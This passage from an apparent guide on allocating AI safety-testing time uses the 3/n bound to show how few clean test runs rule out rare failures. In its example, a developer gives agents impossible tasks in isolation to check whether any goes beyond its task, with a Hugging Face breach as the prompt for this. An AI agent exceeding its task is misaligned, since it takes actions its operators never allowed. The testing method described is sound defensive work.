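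This calculation is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify a project by imagining a large enough disaster, and nobody can tell from experience whether its chance is 0.1% or 1%. A fixed allocation keeps such projects from taking all of a team's time or getting none of it. With 50 person-weeks in a quarter, a team might use 30 to fix the highest-ranked recorded failures, 10 for audits and surveys, and 10 for severe failures with no record. The shares are a matter of judgment. A team whose agents can spend money or run code should reserve more time for severe failures than one whose product suggests film titles, and a team with a new product should give more time to audits because its record is short.

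The team can adjust the shares based on what each one produces. If an audit finds a common failure that nobody had reported, the failure enters the ranking with a measured rate, and the next quarter's audits probably deserve more time. If several quarters of testing for severe failures find nothing, the team can reduce that share, but how far depends on the failure rate that the tests can't rule out. For example, another developer worried by the Hugging Face breach might give its own agents 300 impossible tasks in a securely isolated environment and find that none goes beyond its task. The 3/n bound would then be 1%. If the company planned to run 20,000 such agents, as many as 200 could still go beyond their tasks, so its engineers would have good reason to keep testing.
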